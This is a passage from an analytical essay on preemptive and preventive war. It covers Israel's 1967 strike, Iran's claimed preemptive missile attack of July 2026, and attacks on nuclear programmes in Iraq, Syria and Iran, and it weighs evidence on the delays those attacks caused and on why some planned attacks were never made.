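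On the morning of 5 June, nearly all of Israel's roughly 200 combat aircraft attacked Egyptian airfields, flying low to avoid radar. They destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, most on the ground. Later raids on Syria, Jordan and Iraq brought the day's total to around 400, and Israel lost 19. This is probably the clearest example of a first-strike advantage, because the Egyptian aircraft would have been far harder to destroy in the air.

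Whether Egypt would have attacked is still disputed. According to the historian Michael Oren, Egyptian commanders had planned an offensive for 27 May, and Nasser cancelled it after warnings from Washington and Moscow. By June he seems to have been waiting for Israel to act. He told his commanders on 2 June to expect an Israeli strike within days, and he was about to send his vice-president to Washington for talks. American officials told Israel in late May that they saw no sign of an imminent Egyptian attack. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, said in 1968 that he didn't think Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that Egypt's troops in Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and that "we decided to attack him."

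Defenders of Israel's decision reply that its ministers had no access to Nasser's orders, and that he had publicly said Egypt's aim in a war would be to destroy Israel. An army that isn't going to attack this week may attack the next. This is a good answer to the charge that Israel invented the danger. The strike was also preemptive by RAND's definition, which depends on the attacker's motive.

It doesn't show that war was unavoidable. American officials also expected Israel to win even if Egypt struck first. If they were right, striking first mainly reduced Israel's losses, and in Fearon's model that kind of advantage leaves some settlements that both sides prefer to war. But the cost of keeping the reserves mobilised made it harder for Israel to wait for a settlement. Powell's point that deterrence can cost more than fighting fits Israel's position that June unusually well.

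Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days and captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The victory didn't end the conflict. The Soviet Union soon rebuilt Egypt's air force. Egypt fought Israel along the Suez Canal in 1969 and 1970, and attacked again in October 1973. Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979, when Israel agreed to give back Sinai. Israel still occupies the West Bank.

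### Iran's claim about 29 July 2026

Iran now says that it has acted preemptively too. Its army spokesman, Mohammad Akraminia, said that Iranian doctrine had moved gradually towards preemption since the war of June 2025. Among the latest examples he gave was a missile attack on an American air base and command centre in Jordan on the morning of 29 July 2026, the Iranian news agency ABNA reports. He said the strike stopped an American attack before it could begin. He has also said that US forces were mobilising troops and equipment for further attacks, according to *Iran*, a report by the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News.

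News agencies confirm that Iran fired the missiles, but much of their reporting counts against Akraminia's explanation. Reuters' *US says it intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles in Middle East* (2026) reports that on the day of the attack the Revolutionary Guards, who carried it out, called it a *response* to American actions against Iranian interests. President Trump had halted a two-week bombing campaign a few days earlier. Mediators were trying to bring the two sides back to negotiations when the missiles broke the pause, according to Finley's Associated Press report *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (2026).

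Iran had grounds to expect more bombing. Earlier the same day, Trump had said that without a deal he would "go back" and "finish the job", and had mentioned bridges and power plants as possible targets, according to ANI's *"Attempted surprise attack": Iran launches ballistic missiles against US forces* (2026). But the threat was conditional, and neither Akraminia nor the news agencies have produced evidence that an attack was about to begin.

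The strike did not stop the Americans. CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (2026), from the US military's Middle East command, reported that every missile was intercepted. US forces hit dozens of targets in Iran the next day, explicitly in response. (The missiles flew on the evening of 28 July Washington time, already 29 July in Jordan.) Iran said these raids also hit a residential building and killed two children, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. retaliates against a 'surprise attack' by Iran in Jordan* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

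Akraminia has claimed that an Iranian strike on a base in Jordan caused "serious damage", but it isn't clear that he always means the same strike. In Mint's *Iran announces ‘offensive’ war doctrine*, he says it came before Washington officially joined the conflict. That rules out July, because the United States had been at war with Iran since February. But *Iran’s Emerging “Offensive Doctrine” is Becoming Clearer*, by the analyst Hamidreza Azizi, dates the strike to 17 July. Michigan Public reports that an attack in mid-July killed three American service members at the base. The two sides were exchanging fire almost daily by then, so an attack at that point would be even harder to call preemptive.

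The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suggests a different motive in its *Iran Update Special Report, July 29, 2026* (2026), published with a project of the American Enterprise Institute. It judges that Iran probably hoped to inflict damage or casualties during the pause and so weaken American willingness to contest its control of the Strait of Hormuz. The institute is inferring this from outside and is openly hostile to the Iranian government, but the motive fits the timing, because Iran had just rejected a compromise over the strait. The preemptive label is doubtful in any case, because the war had already started.

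Iran's next move is no clearer. Akraminia said in October that Iran would carry out preemptive operations if necessary, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran ordusu*. The Guards' spokesman, Hossein Mohebi, described the new doctrine more narrowly, saying that if a country attacks Iran, Iran will respond and also launch an offensive of its own, as quoted in Outlook India's *Iran Offensive Doctrine*. Azizi thinks Tehran wants to deter its enemies earlier, by signalling that it might respond even to preparations for an attack.

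That may backfire, because preparations are ambiguous and both sides make them. Stephen N R reports in the Gulf News article *Israel was 'a step away' from attacking Iran* that Israeli security officials fear their own preparations could provoke Iran to strike first. This is the danger in Schelling's model of unreliable warnings.

### Preemptive, preventive or mixed

| Attack | Type | Conditions met | Conditions missing |
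|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1807 | Preventive | The fleet would strengthen whoever held it; the strike was cheap; Denmark couldn't guarantee its neutrality | No Danish attack was in prospect |
| Germany, 1914 | Mixed | Large shift expected by 1917; fair chance of winning at once; a head start mattered | War was never going to be cheap |
| Japan, 1941 | Preventive, combined with conquest | Steep decline; large gain from surprise | Poor chance of winning; the United States could rebuild |
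| China, 1950 | Mixed | American promises were hard to believe; surprise was valuable | A high cost in lives; no American order to attack China |
| Israel, 1967 | Mainly preemptive | Very large first-strike advantage; mutual fear; costly mobilisation | Victory couldn't stop Egypt from rearming |
| Iran, 2026 | Claimed as preemptive, unproven | A public threat of more bombing | The strike gained no visible advantage |

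Reiter counts 1914 and 1950 as preemptive, and German and Chinese leaders did feel pressure to move quickly. But "mixed" seems more accurate, because they also expected their position to get worse later.

Surprise brought large gains in 1941, 1950 and 1967, but only in the opening battles. Each time, the side attacked could still recover, either with its own means or with supplies from allies. Copenhagen was different because a small country lost ships it could not replace, but the attack also turned Denmark into an enemy of Britain.

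In all six cases, governments chose to attack, so these cases can't show how often leaders fear an attack but wait. In October 1973, Israel's leaders feared an attack and decided not to strike first, and the attack came that day.

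## Did the strike buy lasting delay? Iraq, Syria and Iran

The attackers from Copenhagen to Sinai went after ships, troops and aircraft that already existed. A government that bombs a weapons programme is trying to stop weapons its rival doesn't have yet, so the most it can gain is time. The delay is the difference between when the rival gets the weapon after the attack and when it would have got it otherwise. People still argue about Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor because nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and because an attack can make a rival want the weapon more.

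### Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor, near Baghdad, from France in the mid-1970s. Iraq had accepted international inspections, and French technicians worked at the site. Israeli officials still expected Saddam Hussein to use the reactor to make plutonium, and thought he might have a bomb by the mid-1980s. Iranian jets slightly damaged the site in September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s wrecked the reactor before it had started up, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician.

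The favourable reading is that the raid closed off Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb. France never replaced the reactor, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years after the raid. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, sent a satellite photograph of the ruins to the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981, with a note thanking him for making that war easier.

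Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and reached a much less favourable conclusion. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and the inspectors and French staff would have made it hard to do so secretly. After the raid, Saddam started a covert programme to enrich uranium instead. He released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a prominent physicist his government had detained, to run it.

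Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, later said that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. His figures may be too high, since in 2002 he also greatly exaggerated how close Iraq was to a bomb. But the programme certainly grew, and outsiders could see much less of it. Enrichment was a slower and harder route than plutonium, and the Iraqis managed the work badly. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer judged that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the raid.

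Defenders of the raid can argue that Saddam wanted the bomb all along. Hal Brands and David Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how an Arab bomb would make it possible to fight Israel with conventional forces. This is good evidence that he wanted a bomb but weaker evidence of what he would have done with Osirak, because many leaders have wanted nuclear weapons without funding a serious effort to build them.

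Both readings can be right about different years. Suppose a state could build a bomb in five years, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it will choose to. A raid adds five years to the work but raises that chance to 90 per cent. The raid therefore lowers the chance that the state has a bomb from 30 per cent to zero between years five and ten, but raises it from 30 to 90 per cent from year ten onwards. With these numbers, a raid makes sense only if something permanently stops the programme during the extra five years.

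Iraq's nuclear programme ended after a war that Israel hadn't planned. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, lost the war that followed, and had to admit UN inspectors with wide powers. The bombing in that war missed much of the programme. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners started with two nuclear sites on their target list and ended with eight, while inspectors later found about twenty. Some of the French fuel from the Osirak project had also survived, and during the Kuwait crisis the Iraqis had begun a rushed effort to turn reactor fuel into a single bomb. Inspectors took the fuel out of the country and destroyed much of the equipment. The Iraq Survey Group found after 2003 that the programme had never restarted.

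There is no agreed estimate of the delay from the 1981 raid. Israel may have gained several years if Iraq would otherwise have cheated successfully at Osirak. But if French staff and inspectors would have stopped it, Israel gained nothing and helped to create the programme it feared. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more convincing on this point because she explains what the Iraqis could have done with the reactor as well as what Saddam hoped for.

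### Syria's reactor and the Stuxnet worm

Syria was secretly building a reactor in its eastern desert, with help from North Korea, according to American officials. The reactor resembled the one North Korea uses to make plutonium for bombs. It was nearly complete by the summer of 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building had held a reactor, but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear inspections for the UN, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

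President Assad denied that Israel had bombed a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up a new building on the site. Israel didn't publicly admit the attack until 2018, partly so that Assad could avoid retaliating without looking weak. Nobody has published good evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor before his government fell in December 2024.

The raid on Syria is the clearest success among the peacetime raids, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very hard anyway. Supporters also argue that without the raid, the Islamic State might have found a reactor when it captured much of the surrounding region in 2014.

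The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of the about 9,000 centrifuges installed there. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years.

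Ivanka Barzashka disagreed in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), arguing that the evidence of a serious setback was circumstantial and that Iran's capacity to enrich had grown over the same period. The two estimates can be partly reconciled, since a programme can grow and still be smaller than it would have been. But Iran replaced the broken machines and installed more, and a two-year delay is hard to see in its production figures.

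A later act of sabotage, an explosion that cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, had a more obvious result. Iran blamed Israel and within a week began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, much closer to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want. That decision produced the 60 per cent uranium that inspectors can't find today. The explosion wasn't the only reason for it, because Iran also wanted to put pressure on Washington, which had left the 2015 nuclear deal three years earlier.

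### What happens across cases

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, from Allied operations against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway to the raid on Syria. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed a programme, but that the conditions behind those successes were unlikely to hold for Iran.

The record is hard to interpret because there are few cases, and several attacks took place during wars that would have disrupted a nuclear programme anyway. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, for example, when Iran was also short of money and foreign suppliers.

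Attackers don't choose their targets at random either. In a 2010 study, the same two political scientists found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if it belonged to a highly autocratic government, one they had recently fought, or one with very different foreign policy interests. Such governments may be unusually determined to get the bomb even if nobody attacks them, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed programmes could exaggerate how much bombing increases that determination. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about Iraq is more useful here because she compares the same government before and after an attack.

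### Iran before the first war

Iran's programme in 2025 was much bigger than Iraq's or Syria's had been, and inspectors knew a good deal about it. They visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. That included 440.9 kg at 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

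The 60 per cent uranium matters most because well over nine-tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade is already done. The early stages of enrichment take the most work. By an IAEA yardstick, 440.9 kg of this uranium would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

Iran would still have had to build a weapon. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. But before the June war the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic effort to produce a nuclear weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Like Iraq in 1981, Iran had the option of building a bomb but had made no publicly known decision to do so, though it was far closer than Iraq had been to having the material for one.

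Inspectors also didn't know how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 they had lost access to the workshops that made them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran agreed to let inspectors in, but they cancelled the visit when the bombing started the next day. They still don't know exactly where the plant is.

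### June 2025 and the argument over damage

Israel attacked Iran for twelve days, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In *Israel and the Real Lessons of the Strikes on Iran*, Deptula, a retired American air force general, counts 1,500 Israeli combat sorties and more than 900 targets, and considers the results decisive. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. More than 1,000 people died in Iran, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 in Israel.

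President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability. Other official estimates from the following weeks varied widely:

- a preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which journalists obtained within days, put the delay at a few months;
- the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities;
- the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, and probably closer to two.

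In November, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the strikes had delayed Iran "considerably" but that it knew enough to rebuild, CNA reported.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iran could well need years to replace two large enrichment plants, but it might need much less time to make a first bomb if it kept its 60 per cent uranium and could run a small hidden plant. That time depends on how much of the uranium survived, which no inspector has been able to check. The IAEA and Western powers believed in early 2026 that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that by September the IAEA was saying only that it believed more than 200 kg remained at one site. That alone would be enough for at least four bombs by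 the same yardstick.

Iran says it stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If so, the June war stopped the programme's most dangerous activity, at least for a time, which is more than Stuxnet achieved.

The war also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Foreign Minister Araghchi agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. But European governments had already begun to restore UN sanctions, partly over Iran's failure to account for its uranium. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and in November Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

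Iran let inspectors back into unbombed sites. By 27 February 2026 they had visited all of these at least once, except a power plant in early construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not entered any of the bombed sites. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing.

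| | Before 13 June 2025 | 27 February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Almost daily | Unbombed sites only | Bushehr power plant only |
| Uranium at 60 per cent | 440.9 kg, nearly all verified | Unverified for eight months | Unverified for 17 months |
| Enrichment | Under way at Natanz and Fordow | Stopped, according to Iran | No independent check |

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. It could do that before the June war but not afterwards. Debs and Monteiro argue that a stronger state may attack on suspicion when it can't see a rival's programme, and Israel and the United States made Iran's programme much harder to see by bombing it.

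### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators. This war was much larger. The American operation, Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. After about a month, Israel had carried out more than 10,000 airstrikes in Iran, Lebanon and elsewhere, and the Americans had hit tens of thousands of targets, according to *In Iran, US and Israeli air power has been successful*, an opinion article in The Indian Express. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba replaced him.

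The damage the IAEA could see at nuclear sites was less extensive than in June 2025. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. A structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr was also damaged. An accident at a working power reactor could harm people far beyond Iran, which is one reason Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack any nuclear facility.

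Iran responded by attacking targets across the region, including data centres in the Gulf, and by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supplies had passed. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports.

In the first days of the campaign, six American service members died and a possible strike on a school killed more than 100 children, according to Newsbeast's *«Epic Fury»*, a Greek report that relays the Financial Times. By mid-May the campaign had cost the United States about $29 billion, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole* by the pseudonymous military-history blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2026).

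He also cites a Washington Post report on a confidential CIA assessment that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its prewar missiles and 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. Trump had told reporters that 18 or 19 per cent of Iran's missile capability remained. The CIA found that Iran had reopened nearly all of its underground missile stores and was repairing damaged missiles. These estimates are second-hand, but they are a reason not to judge a campaign by the number of targets it hit.

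The heaviest fighting ended with a ceasefire in April. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States resumed bombing for two weeks in July. In September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026), but they didn't reach an agreement. Earlier that month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but Russia and China can veto any action there.

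By early December the two sides were still deadlocked. Iran was demanding that ships coordinate their passage with its armed forces, and the US Navy was helping tankers through without Iranian permission. On 29 November Iran's Revolutionary Guards said two more tankers had hit mines, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Shipping in the week to 18 November was about 65 per cent below its prewar level, according to the opposition channel Iran International, cited in Standart's Bulgarian report *Пробив*.

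Trump had suggested in November that he didn't need a deal. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met all seven of Iran's conditions. These include the withdrawal of American forces from the area around Iran, compensation for war damage and an end to US sanctions, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

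Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September and nowhere else, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran now argues it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. It also accuses its enemies of using the IAEA's findings as cover for military action, because attacks followed such findings in both wars. Washington has deepened this suspicion by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy.

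### What airpower could and couldn't do

In August, the law professor Schmitt (2026) judged the campaign against the US Air Force's own doctrine in *Strategic Attack on Iran*. American forces quickly won control of the air and badly damaged Iran's armed forces, but Schmitt concluded that five months of bombing had not produced the political results Washington wanted. The Strait of Hormuz had been open when the operation began, and by August Iran controlled it.

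He explains the failure partly by the order of events. A state that uses force to coerce relies on the threat of worse to come. By killing the supreme leader on the first night, the attackers carried out their greatest threat before bargaining had begun, and convinced the government that it was fighting for survival. After that they could only threaten more of what Iran had already endured. Iran also didn't need to match American airpower, because shipowners will stay out of a strait if they think they might meet a few mines or missiles there.

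Schmitt concludes that only Iranian declarations and inspectors on the ground can account for the uranium, because nobody can tell from the air exactly what was inside a bombed building or whether someone had moved the contents first. Iraq's experience in the 1990s supports his conclusion.

He also recalls the Allied bombing of Schweinfurt in the Second World War. The town's factories made most of Germany's ball bearings, so planners expected arms production to collapse. The raids did heavy damage, but the Germans had stockpiles, bought bearings abroad and redesigned machines to use fewer of them. Iran's stockpile of 60 per cent uranium may similarly reduce the effect of the strikes, since it would let Iran skip most of the work the bombed plants used to do.

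Others think the campaign achieved more. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) summarises Lance Gordon's argument that the strikes have indefinitely limited Iran's nuclear, proxy and conventional power. He compares this with the containment of Iraq after 1991, but the comparison is only partly convincing. Containing Iraq depended on inspectors who could go almost anywhere, at least until 1998, and on sanctions that all five permanent members of the Security Council had voted for. Iran is weaker than it was, but it gives inspectors very little access and still has a hold over world oil supplies that Saddam lacked after 1991.

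*Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a more careful case for airpower. It argues that air attacks alone have had "stunning results" when they had suitable objectives, citing the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in June 2025. But killing one person or wrecking one plant is a much smaller objective than ending a programme. *On the Limits of Airpower* (2025), from Lawyers, Guns & Money, points out that Iran refused to yield on Israel's main demands even after the June war left Israel free to fly where it liked over Iran.

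### Delay, resolve and the second war

Osirak and the Syrian reactor were both single plants built with foreign help, and neither had begun to make plutonium. The strikes had different results because Iraq had much more to fall back on, including oil money, hundreds of trained scientists and a leader willing to spend heavily. Syria seems to have had little besides the reactor and its North Korean suppliers. Israel's silence may also have helped in 2007. It had announced the 1981 raid the next day, which humiliated Saddam in public, but two cases aren't enough to show how much the publicity mattered.

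| Attack | What the target still had | Response | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Scientists, money, some reactor fuel | A larger secret programme | Disputed, from none to several years |
| Syria, 2007 | Very little | Denial, no known rebuilding | Permanent so far |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Most of its centrifuges and the skill to make more | More centrifuges | None to two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | Probably most of its 60 per cent uranium, and much of its expertise | Inspectors shut out of bombed sites | A few months to two years |

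A strike seems most likely to cause lasting delay when it comes early, destroys something the target can't make for itself, and leaves outsiders able to see or prevent any rebuilding. The 2025 attack on Iran met none of these conditions. Iran had been enriching uranium for almost two decades and made its own centrifuges, and the IAEA lost much of its access because of the attack.

It is less clear whether the attacks hardened Iran's resolve. Ali Khamenei, who publicly held that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, is now dead, and Schmitt describes his son as at least as hardline. Iranian leaders have also seen twice what can happen to a country that comes close to a bomb without building one. These are good reasons to expect Iran to want nuclear weapons more, but there is no public evidence that it has decided to build them. In Iraq's case, the outside world didn't learn the size of the secret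 programme until ten years after the raid.

The June strikes may have bought time even though a second war began only eight months after the first. Even the Pentagon's lower estimate of the delay was a year, so if that estimate was right, Washington went back to war before the time had run out. Washington also gave reasons for the second war besides the nuclear programme. But if it was right that Iran was building missiles to shield that programme, Iran had responded to the first attack by trying to make the next one harder.

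Defenders of repeated strikes can argue that delaying a determined state takes more than one attack. Israel had weakened Iran's air defences in June 2025, which made it easier to attack again in February. If each strike brought few losses and little risk, and delayed the rival by a year or two, a government might reasonably keep striking until the rival's policy or rulers changed.

The 2026 war is strong evidence against the assumption that later strikes will be limited and inexpensive. It has involved thousands of strikes and the closure of a strait, and has cost tens of billions of dollars, yet the uranium is still unaccounted for. The second war is therefore evidence that the first was not a lasting solution, though it doesn't count against the narrower claim that the June strikes interrupted Iran's enrichment.

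## What held states back? Attacks that were planned and not made

Governments that fear a rival's growth usually arm, look for allies, negotiate or put up with the change rather than attack. A few have planned an attack and then decided against it, and those decisions are the best evidence of what restrains a state that has a motive to strike.

### How rare are attacks made out of fear?

Reiter's list of three preemptive wars comes from his 1995 study of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, which used a standard dataset that includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He argues that preemptive wars are rare partly for political reasons. A state that fires first may lose sympathy abroad and the support of its allies, and its leaders often decide that the military advantage isn't worth that risk.

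Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, got a much higher figure, partly because he counted preventive wars too. His data cover 79 wars from 1816 to 1997 and classify each state as content with the status quo or "revisionist" (wanting change). He assumed that a war was preemptive or preventive if a contented state attacked a revisionist one. That gives 19 to 33 per cent of the wars, depending on the coding rules. His best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars.

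This doesn't refute Reiter, because the data don't record how soon the attackers expected trouble, so Lindley can't separate the preemptive wars from the preventive ones. His shortcut is also crude because it gives a single label to cases with mixed motives, such as Japan in 1941, which both feared decline and wanted an empire.

Both counts cover only wars that took place, but *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) also covers attacks that were only considered. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons, and tested what made such cases more likely. The estimate for past violent conflict, one of the three risk factors mentioned earlier, was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which is very unlikely to be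 due to chance. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code and got the same number. This confirms the calculation but not the judgements about which governments seriously considered a strike.

In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from targeting nuclear programmes. This seems to contradict what leaders have said about their own decisions, probably because the study groups attacks that were carried out with ones that governments only considered. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India never attacked Kahuta partly because officials feared condemnation abroad. India still looks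 undeterred in the study's data because it seriously considered an attack.

Fuhrmann lists more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials since 1941, most of them during wars already under way. Outside wartime, most planned attacks were never carried out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona facility during the 1967 crisis, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant but didn't get it.

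### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, and for several years after that it had far more of them than the Soviet Union. Some Americans wanted to use this lead before it disappeared. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The White House disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

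The idea came back in 1954, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower had wondered about something similar the year before, but he rejected the proposal. At the end of 1954 his administration adopted a policy paper that ruled out preventive war.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, says that preventive war "never got a serious hearing" in Washington, and that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Truman's description of preventive wars as weapons of dictators supports this. But there were also good military reasons for restraint. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that dropping the planned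 number of bombs on Soviet cities would not force a surrender or do much to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence was also poor. Shortly before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for one was 1953.

Moral aversion may well explain why Truman didn't ask for serious plans. His generals could never promise him a quick and easy victory, so it is harder to know whether moral aversion would have stopped him if they had.

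### The United States and China, 1963 to 1964

President Kennedy went much further in exploring an attack on China's programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history based on declassified records, cites an adviser as saying that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs gave the Pentagon a list of ways to make China sign a nuclear test ban. The options included propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon.

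Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, was not known for caution, but he called open military force unrealistic. He pointed out that even if China signed under pressure, it might not keep its word. He also expected retaliation, and thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether China backed down quickly or a wider war followed.

Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, suggested a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou without being shot down. He had approved the failed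 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier, and wanted better intelligence this time.

The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, after Kennedy's death. It needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack instead.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first civilian official to study the costs and benefits of an attack in detail. He saw real advantages in destroying the programme, since India and Japan would then have less reason to build their own bombs. But he warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were. A successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and an unprovoked attack would be hard to justify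 to other countries.

Johnson had concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces couldn't reach the United States. If he was right, the United States would have taken all these risks to prevent a bomb it could tolerate.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his senior advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, and attacks on the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for other reasons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, had wanted to consider the use of force more seriously. Ten days later he raised joint action with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also campaigning as the candidate of peace in the November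 election.

China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium and had concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou, but it contained uranium. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had been making weapons-grade uranium since January, and a raid on Baotou alone would have missed it. Robert Johnson's study, relying on faulty intelligence, had described the Lanzhou plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete.

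Johnson was broadly right that China would be a cautious nuclear power. His worry about India was also justified, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later, the Soviet government was the one asking about an attack. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969 and clashed again in August. That month, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

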